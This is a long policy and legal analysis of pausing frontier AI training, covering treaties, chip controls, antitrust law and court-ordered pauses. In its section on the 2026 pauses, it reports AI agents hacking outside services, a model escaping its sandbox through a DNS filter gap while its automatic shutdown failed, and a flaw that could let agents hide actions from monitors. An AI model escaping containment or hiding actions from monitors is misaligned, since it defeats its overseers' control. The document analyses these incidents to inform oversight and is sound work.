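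The general law of treaties offers a peaceful response to a breach, but using it may defeat the purpose of a pause. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach is an unjustified rejection of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty must usually agree unanimously before they end it or suspend it altogether. But if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own duties. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a pause treaty would very probably qualify. If China secretly carried out a prohibited run, the United States could lawfully start training again, which may be fair but would leave both countries racing.

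### Halting the production of training chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed pausing the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Their proposal would control the supply of hardware instead of judging individual training runs. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article by the economist Barry Eichengreen with Fithian and Holliday, summarises it.

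Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Some of these chips would have one approved model built permanently into the circuits. Governments would register the existing training chips, check that nobody used them for training, and phase them out as the new ones arrived. People could keep using current AI systems, and scientists might still train models at a few internationally supervised sites.

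The plan depends on AI chips having few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. A few governments could therefore enforce the halt without proving anything about a particular model.

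The same feature makes the proposal slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that designing and manufacturing new hardware normally takes years. In the meantime, developers would still own large numbers of training chips. William Fithian, who co-wrote the proposal, accepts in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that governments would need a separate plan for those chips. A halt in production could prevent the races of the 2030s, but it would not stop a run already under way.

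### Objections and replies

#### Verification

Sceptics doubt that states could detect cheating on a pause treaty. Training happens inside ordinary-looking buildings, and chips that run existing models for customers could also be used to train new ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions, which for AI could include the features of a training run and the computing resources used for it. Many of the tools for this are still in development.

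Fithian replies that cheating on a useful scale would be very hard to hide. He estimates in Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. He also thinks China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Such expensive equipment leaves records when companies buy it, sell it or deduct it from their taxes. The MIRI draft uses a similar argument to set its limit on unmonitored chips at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

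That reply is convincing for a single large data centre but weaker for many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but the method is improving.

Human inspectors could detect some violations that hardware checks, such as chip counts, would miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan to place American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. This would expose each country's companies to auditors from a rival power, which governments worried about espionage may find harder to accept than the pause itself.

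Governments would have to prepare whatever method they prefer before they needed it. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes gathering large chip clusters into monitored data centres and tracking production closely, so that states could still restrain training if they later decided it was too dangerous.

#### Rivalry

Another objection is that neither the United States nor China will agree to a pause. President Trump dismissed the risks in September 2026 and said the United States had to stay ahead of China (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, calls a global pause "structurally unlikely".

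Supporters of a treaty mostly accept that the political will is missing. Scher and colleagues insist on an agreement that includes China because they estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and they propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. Semafor reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also advocates a temporary pause by both countries.

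In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that states would keep to a pause because they are in a repeated game. A government that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state gains 10 points a year from a pause that both sides keep, 30 a year from secret cheating and 2 a year after the agreement collapses. Over ten years, keeping the agreement is worth 100 points. If its rival catches the cheating after one year, the state gets 30 + (9 × 2) = 48. If the cheating stays hidden for four years, it gets (4 × 30) + (6 × 2) = 132. In this example, cheating leaves a state better off only if it stays secret for at least about three years, so fast detection matters more than trust.

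The argument is sound if both players can continue after one loses a round, but it fails if a secret project could gain a permanent advantage or cause a disaster, since there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. MIRI's researchers fear this, which is why their draft has such low limits and intrusive inspections. The chip proposal concedes that politicians may lack the patience for long-term cooperation.

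#### Thresholds that go out of date

A computing limit becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, a drop by a factor of 81. That is just above the level at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft.

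The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Under one proposal, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues would leave revisions to the safety institutes, which could also add other measures.

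MIRI's draft would let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise the limits would have to keep falling until they covered home computers. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their plan. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would face a stronger free speech challenge than a halt to training, because it would directly restrict the exchange of ideas.

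Better methods would eventually weaken controls on chip production as well. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, but that secret factories would become feasible if much simpler chips were enough to break the limit.

### Company A under a pause treaty

No existing international promise would stop Company A's run. Its government may have endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and signed the Framework Convention, but neither requires a halt. Another state that feared an attack by the company's agents would first need a court with jurisdiction. It would then have to show urgency, and the experts cannot establish that.

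Under the conditional treaty, a safety institute could find the risk unacceptable based on Company A's own test result and the two missing safeguards, without having to predict an attack. Under the MIRI draft, the cyber result might not matter, because a frontier-size run would almost certainly be over the limit. Company A could not then resume the run just by installing the isolated network and the monitoring.

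If Company A were in the United States, an official would still need an act of Congress to enforce either treaty against it. The proposal to halt chip production would not affect this run, because Company A already has its chips.

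## When competing developers agree to pause together

Governments have not agreed to halt frontier training, so the leading developers might try to agree on a pause among themselves. A joint pause would answer the objection that a company that stops alone gives its lead to a less careful rival. But the agreement may violate antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, and the companies could be sued for keeping it.

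### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Courts apply the stricter per se rule to a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, and treat them as illegal without considering the companies' justification. Agreements to limit output normally fall under the same rule, as the Supreme Court noted in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about a cap on televised college football. The Court used the rule of reason there because a sports league can't exist without some joint rules, but it still struck down the cap.

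A joint pause would stop competitors from developing products they would otherwise sell, so a claimant would call it an output limit. The developers could reasonably reply that judges have no experience with such pacts and so should not apply the per se rule to them. They would have more trouble comparing themselves to a sports league, since each already sells models without any pact.

An agreement among competitors to slow research can restrain trade even before there is a product to sell. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced smog. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the theory. AI developers who paused together would also be agreeing not to race each other, though they would be delaying a danger, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety improvement.

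The Justice Department can prosecute serious antitrust violations as crimes, and customers can claim three times their losses. As a hypothetical example, suppose business customers spent $8 billion on the companies' models during a pause and would have spent 5% less if newer models had arrived on time. Their loss would be $400 million, and a court would award $1.2 billion. They could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

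### Why safety is a difficult justification

The rule of reason may not help either, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless work and make buildings dangerous.

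The Supreme Court did not ask whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason considers only an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. It called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing makes them careless would be making nearly the same argument, so a judge might refuse to count the pause's main benefit.

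Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more generous to a joint pause because the risks from AI are catastrophic and mostly fall on people who are not party to any transaction. A stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks never had the chance to bargain for more careful work, as an engineer's client can by paying more.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine exempts a restriction from the per se rule if it is reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have weakened their position by talking about slowing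 down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

The doctrine could help a joint testing programme in which no company continues past a failed test until engineers have found the fault. It is much less useful for a pact that stops everybody for six months, even if the companies call it a safety protocol, because the restriction serves no larger project.

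### Four ways to organise a pause

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
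3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the antitrust risk depends on which one the developers choose. In the first, developers make no commitments, and each decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little risk here because section 1 applies only to agreements. But developers have little reason to expect their rivals to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological catastrophe, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and no developer paused.

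In the second version, the developers sign a contract to commission outside tests, notify one another of failures, and pause until they meet the thresholds. This version carries the greatest antitrust risk because competitors directly promise one another to cut back research and supply. A court could well apply the per se rule.

In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one developer's model fails the auditor's tests, the auditor tells the others, and their contracts require them to pause too. Felstead considers this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. But one developer's failure still reduces the others' output.

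A court may also find an agreement among competitors that signed only separate contracts. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a retailer had persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, assuring each that its rivals would do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another. A developer that signs with the auditor only because its rivals are signing would be in a similar position. The risk would be lower if the auditor could pause only the company whose model had failed, but the scheme would then do little to coordinate pauses among developers.

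In the fourth version, the law requires the pause. A company that pauses because a statute requires it does not violate antitrust law. Developers who cannot agree to a pause without antitrust risk may still lobby Congress together for such a statute, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court set out in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

### The features that prove an agreement

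In June 2026, Anthropic described what a credible pause would require. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Felstead identifies a dilemma for companies that agree to pause. A pause is more likely to hold if they make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and penalise anyone who defects, but these features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Claimants would have a signed text and a file of inspection reports, whereas in cartel cases they often have to piece together a secret deal from phone records and hotel bills.

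Publishing the agreement might still help the companies. Prosecutors may be less inclined to bring criminal charges over a public safety pact, and a detailed text could show, under the rule of reason, that the restriction went no further than necessary. Vague terms would be a poor solution because they would make the pause less likely to hold, and a court might infer an agreement anyway.

### Separate promises with the same trigger

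Developers might hope to avoid the problem by publishing separate commitments that all require a pause at the same threshold, since identical conduct alone is not an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company might have made that choice on its own.

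Companies can form an agreement without speaking to one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. The letter asked them to require minimum ticket prices for some showings of their films, and they largely did so. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others taking part, and went along with it.

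The result therefore depends partly on whether each company has reason to keep its promise regardless of what its rivals do. A company that stops when its own model fails a test has such a reason, because it wants to avoid liability for an attack. A promise to stop only if rivals stop looks more like an invitation to agree. Anthropic came close to this in its June essay, where it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

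The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to describe how the company would stop undercutting its main rival. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was discussing public safety and proposed no prices or dates, but the Valassis case shows that making an offer in public is not a defence.

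The Seoul commitments are easier to defend against an antitrust claim than an agreement to pause together. The companies all accepted the same text, but each must act on its own thresholds and results without waiting for the others. For the same reason, an individual commitment made before any dispute is probably the safest basis for a pause under antitrust law.

### Shelters in existing American law

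The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can limit damages to the actual loss. Joint safety tests and shared benchmarks would probably qualify for these protections, but a pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. Developers could argue that training is neither marketing nor supply, but the act also excludes most restrictions on a member's other research.

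*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes amending the act to create a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process for allowing output limits that demonstrably reduce risk. The act already protects standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not the companies taking part. This matters for the industry standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were developing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

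Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue over the proposed conduct, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and it does not bind state attorneys general or private claimants. The process often takes months, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes, so a letter would come too late for a run that crosses a threshold this week. Companies could, however, request one for a plan to share an auditor, long before anybody needed to pause.

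Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies to support national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Unlike the act's powers to command companies, section 708 has no expiry date. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement to produce less would be an unusual use of the section, and the attorney general would have to find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the purpose. The bigger obstacle is that the President, who must approve the agreement, opposes a slowdown.

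Informal government support would not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to keep prices high, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. The White House Accord therefore does not protect its signatories if they use their standard-setting meetings to agree on a slowdown.

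### The exemption in European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
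- every restriction is indispensable; and
- the companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies have to prove all four conditions. Benefits outside the market can count toward an exemption. In 1999, the European Commission exempted an agreement between washing machine manufacturers, who together held most of the European market, to stop making and importing the least efficient models. In doing so, it took account of the benefit to society from lower pollution. Developers would have a better chance of getting a regulator to consider a safety argument under EU law than under *Professional Engineers*.

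The manufacturers removed only their worst machines, whereas a broad pause would hold back every new frontier model. The pause would fail the third condition if better sandboxes offered the same protection. Agreements that simply reduce supply are hard to defend. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that Irish beef processors had aimed to restrict competition by agreeing to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, although they could still argue for an exemption.

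Competitors can also break competition law through agreements they make during legitimate technical work. Clubic reports that the Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while cooperating on emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a joint safety standard and promised never to exceed it could face the same charge.

### Professional standards for AI engineers

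*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for people who build AI, comparable to the American Medical Association, could adopt an ethical rule against building unsafe AI. Some Supreme Court opinions have treated professional rules more leniently than agreements between companies. To qualify for that leniency, the rule would have to come from a professional body, avoid directly affecting price or output, and correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work.

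Even in *Professional Engineers*, the Court accepted that ethical norms can promote competition. A rule that no member may work on a run without live monitoring concerns how engineers work, not how much their employers produce. A rule against working on any model above a certain size would be much closer to an output limit. The paper claims only that there is a plausible argument for judging such rules under the rule of reason, and does not predict that they would survive that review.

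AI engineers also have no licensing system like the one doctors have. A company could replace an engineer who refused to work on an unsafe run, unless enough others refused too.

### Amodei's three steps and the official response

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked for government help with the antitrust problem. In his essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

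1. **Embedded evaluators.** The outside evaluators who reappear in his November principles would check safety practices and commitments, including during training. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify them.

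Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the first step needs no coordination between competitors. The second could involve limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, all of which raise antitrust questions. Amodei accepts that some of this is "legally challenging" and suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers in a footnote. After *Socony-Vacuum*, mediation alone would be risky. An agency could promise not to sue, but only Congress could remove the threat of private lawsuits under federal law.

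Officials gave little encouragement to the request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, expressing a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the request a pretext for a cartel. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

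The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He suggested that existing law allows cooperation on safety, and pointed to a 2014 government statement on sharing information about cyber threats. That statement covers technical warnings but does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development.

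OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, likewise saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. He and Amodei may both be right, since Lehane was describing conversations about safety, while Amodei also wants limits on progress. In his November essay, Amodei describes the second step as governments and industry working together, and focuses on legislation. That puts his plan closer to the fourth design, which has the least antitrust risk.

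### A narrow exemption and its critics

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with House colleagues in July that would protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, covers six kinds of risk, including cyber weapons and the loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. A court could still stop a delay that was likely to increase those risks.

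Just Security, whose writers helped to develop an earlier version of the proposal, defends the bill by comparing it to a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The word "exclusively" could cause trouble, because a company that is ahead nearly always gains when its rivals slow down. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still pushing for additions to that bill in November, so the clause could change or disappear before a final vote.

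The objection that Amodei's legislative plan would shut out competitors also applies to an antitrust exemption. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic gains an advantage if the state imposes on its rivals a burden Anthropic has already accepted. It also complains that Amodei does not explain his prediction that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the independence of evaluators and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An auditor that depends on one developer for so much money would be a poor choice to decide when that developer's competitors must stop.

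These are good reasons to reject a general exemption, which Felstead also opposes. They are weaker reasons against allowing a short pause with a published trigger, a neutral auditor and advance notice to the government. Customers might still pay more for a few weeks, but the companies would find it hard to turn such a pause into a lasting cartel.

### Company A and its rival

Company A can stop its own run today without any antitrust risk, because it made its commitment alone and the trigger is its own test result. Suppose instead that its chief executive emails Company B, whose model is about three weeks from the same threshold, and proposes that both companies stop for six months. Company B replies "agreed". The emails prove an agreement between competitors, and *Professional Engineers* would make it difficult to defend that agreement on safety grounds.

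Company A would do better to stop its run, publish the test result, warn Company B about the technical danger, and let Company B decide for itself. If Company B has published a similar commitment, it will soon have its own duty to stop. If Company B continues anyway, Company A can report its concerns to the attorney general or ask legislators to act.

If the Schiff and Banks bill became law, the two companies could notify the Justice Department and then pause together. They would still need to prove their motives in any later lawsuit. They could lose the defence over an email in which a manager looked forward to six months without new competition.

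## Writing, supervising and ending a pause

Whether Company A stops its training run voluntarily or under a court order, someone must write down exactly what stops, who checks that it has stopped, and when training may start again. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their training twice in 2026, and their choices are the best evidence of what a pause means in practice.

### The four pauses of 2026

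OpenAI's first pause followed the July breach, in which its agents also hacked four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped every research job in which a frontier model could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment projects as engineers moved work into more secure systems.

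After its 7 August warning about Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI also stopped any work on that model that did not meet the new security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, so this was not a government order. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted once new safety and security requirements, which OpenAI had written itself, were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold then, although a decision based mainly on danger might have restarted them first.

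OpenAI's second pause was wider, covering "all training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" of its most capable models, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's filter for DNS, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to this escape.

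OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after 11 days, when it resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Florida's attorney general had filed his motion only three days before the restart, so OpenAI could have argued only briefly that the pause made an order unnecessary. The company disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

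OpenAI would resume only when it was itself confident in additional safeguards. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and cut off internet access, creating what its post *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "an offline world". A day before that post, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

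Anthropic's first pause was narrower and lasted several weeks. After the summer's hacking incidents, the company suspended the RL environments it considered higher-risk. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks with the tools for doing them, so a company can, for instance, withdraw the tasks that involve attacking networks and continue training on the rest.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January to strengthen alignment and better protect the model's weights. No incident prompted this pause, the company's second. Current Claude models remain available, and more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports from the essay's notes that smaller-scale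 research also continues and will make up part of the lost time. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate pause from an ordinary training schedule. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have moved its computing power to post-training anyway. Another thought an employee would reveal it if the company had passed off a planned change as a pause. The company's original timetable would help settle the question, but outsiders do not have it.

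Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a claimant would cite it if a developer told a judge that a short pause would be ruinous.

### What an order has to settle

The companies could leave their pauses vague because they interpreted the terms themselves. A court order has to be clearer.

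A pause order must first define the activity it prohibits. The July breach happened during a test, so an order against "training" alone would not have covered it, but OpenAI's September wording would have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and an order should specify which of them it covers. It should also identify the model by more than its name. The runs OpenAI held back in August were for future versions of Astra, and a company could argue that an order naming "Astra" did not apply to them.

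Somebody then has to measure the model. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, UA.News reports. Perplexity also doesn't show directly whether a model can break into a computer. OpenAI's definition of Critical is more relevant, and a model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. But lawyers could argue at length about "many" and "hardened", so an order should name the test, the score and the tester.

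The order also needs terms for ending the pause. A pause with only an end date may expire before anyone has fixed the problem, while a pause that ends only when the developer meets a condition may drag on because the two sides disagree about whether the developer has met it. A judge can combine the two by letting the developer resume early if it meets the condition and requiring a new hearing to extend the pause past a set date.

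The remaining terms of a pause order cover exceptions, reporting and penalties. Both companies continued safety work during their pauses, and an order that stopped this work could delay the repairs needed to end the pause. OpenAI disclosed its October restart 22 days afterward, but a court would need to know before training resumed. Neither company would have faced a penalty for resuming too early.

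### Specific wording and security

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a federal court's injunction to give the judge's reasons, state its terms specifically, and describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail. The order may not describe those acts by referring to the complaint or another document. A judge who simply ordered Company A to "comply with its safety framework" would therefore risk reversal, even if the framework were clear. The order should repeat the threshold and the safeguards in full. Florida's rule for its own courts is similar.

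In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge ordered a dockworkers' union to obey an arbitrator's award. The union's lawyer asked what that required, but the judge would not explain. He later held the union in contempt. The Supreme Court threw out both the order and the contempt finding because the order did not make clear what the union had to do.

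Even a fairly clear order can fail in borderline cases. Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a court should not hold a party in civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the party's conduct. A developer's lawyers can raise doubt about the meaning of almost any technical term, so a drafter should define the few that matter and leave out the rest.

Rule 65 also requires the claimant to post security. It exempts the federal government but not a state suing in federal court. The judge sets the amount. A developer that later wins can usually recover no more than that amount, and the Supreme Court wrote in *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983) that a wrongly enjoined party has no claim for damages without a bond. If a judge accepts a token sum from a nonprofit, the developer bears almost all the loss from a mistaken order, which is a good reason to keep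 the first order short. In state court, California exempts its attorney general from posting security, and Florida lets a judge waive the bond for the state.

### How a judge can supervise engineers

A pause raises technical questions every day, such as whether a particular job counts as training or whether a new network is isolated. A federal judge can appoint an expert, often called a special master or monitor, to help answer them.

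The antitrust litigation against Microsoft shows what such an expert may do. In 1998 a federal appeals court cancelled the appointment of the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master because the trial judge had asked him to decide the central issues in the dispute. Under a later judgment, in 2002, three software specialists instead checked Microsoft's compliance, with access to its source code and at its expense. Their work lasted much longer than planned, as the court extended parts of the judgment from 2007 to 2011, largely because Microsoft struggled to produce adequate technical documents.

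An AI monitor should likewise report facts, such as whether a model's weights are changing, and leave the judge to interpret them. The order should also limit the monitor to as few questions as possible, since a training run may end long before a committee finishes a thorough review.

One of OpenAI's August rules shows how to reduce the need for expert judgement. When its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that the agents are dangerous. In September, however, the shutdown system failed, so an order should require a test of the switch as well as a rule about when to use it.

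### Checking that a run has stopped

Embedded evaluators are the most useful check available now. They can ask an engineer what a job is for, which cannot be learned from a meter. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But evaluators can currently work inside a company only if it invites them, so a court would have to guarantee their access.

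A large training run also leaves logs of which chips it used and when, along with saved copies of the weights. An expert can compare two copies to tell whether the model has changed. But the company keeps the logs and could alter them. If it sent the monitor a digital fingerprint of the logs each day, the monitor could detect later edits, but not a job that the company never logged.

Power use is easy to measure, but it doesn't always show what the chips are doing. A cluster of 100,000 chips might draw more than 100 megawatts, and the electricity company's meter would show if it went idle. During a pause, though, a developer would probably use the same chips to serve customers, so the cluster would keep drawing power. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step, which can make power use rise and fall in a recognisable pattern. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to recognise because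 the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. Power records are therefore better evidence that a pre-training run has stopped than that an RL run has.

Controls built into the chips would reduce the need for trust, but they are the least ready option. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe caps on the number of operations a chip may perform, licences that it needs to keep running, and limits on how many chips can work together. They also propose a registry of chips and identity checks on buyers. They concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes, so a judge who had to stop a run now would have to rely on people and logs.

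### Progress elsewhere during a pause

Anthropic's delay shows that a pause in one large run does not stop research. Engineers can still use small experiments to find better data or training methods, then apply them when the large run starts. The developer therefore loses less progress than the length of the pause suggests. This weakens both the developer's claim of hardship and the claimant's argument that the pause gives safety researchers time to catch up.

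A well-written order makes it harder to move the work elsewhere. Under Rule 65, an injunction binds the company, its officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Company A could not avoid the order by having a foreign subsidiary or a cloud provider continue the run. But the injunction does not bind an independent rival, or an engineer who leaves to join one and works there on something new.

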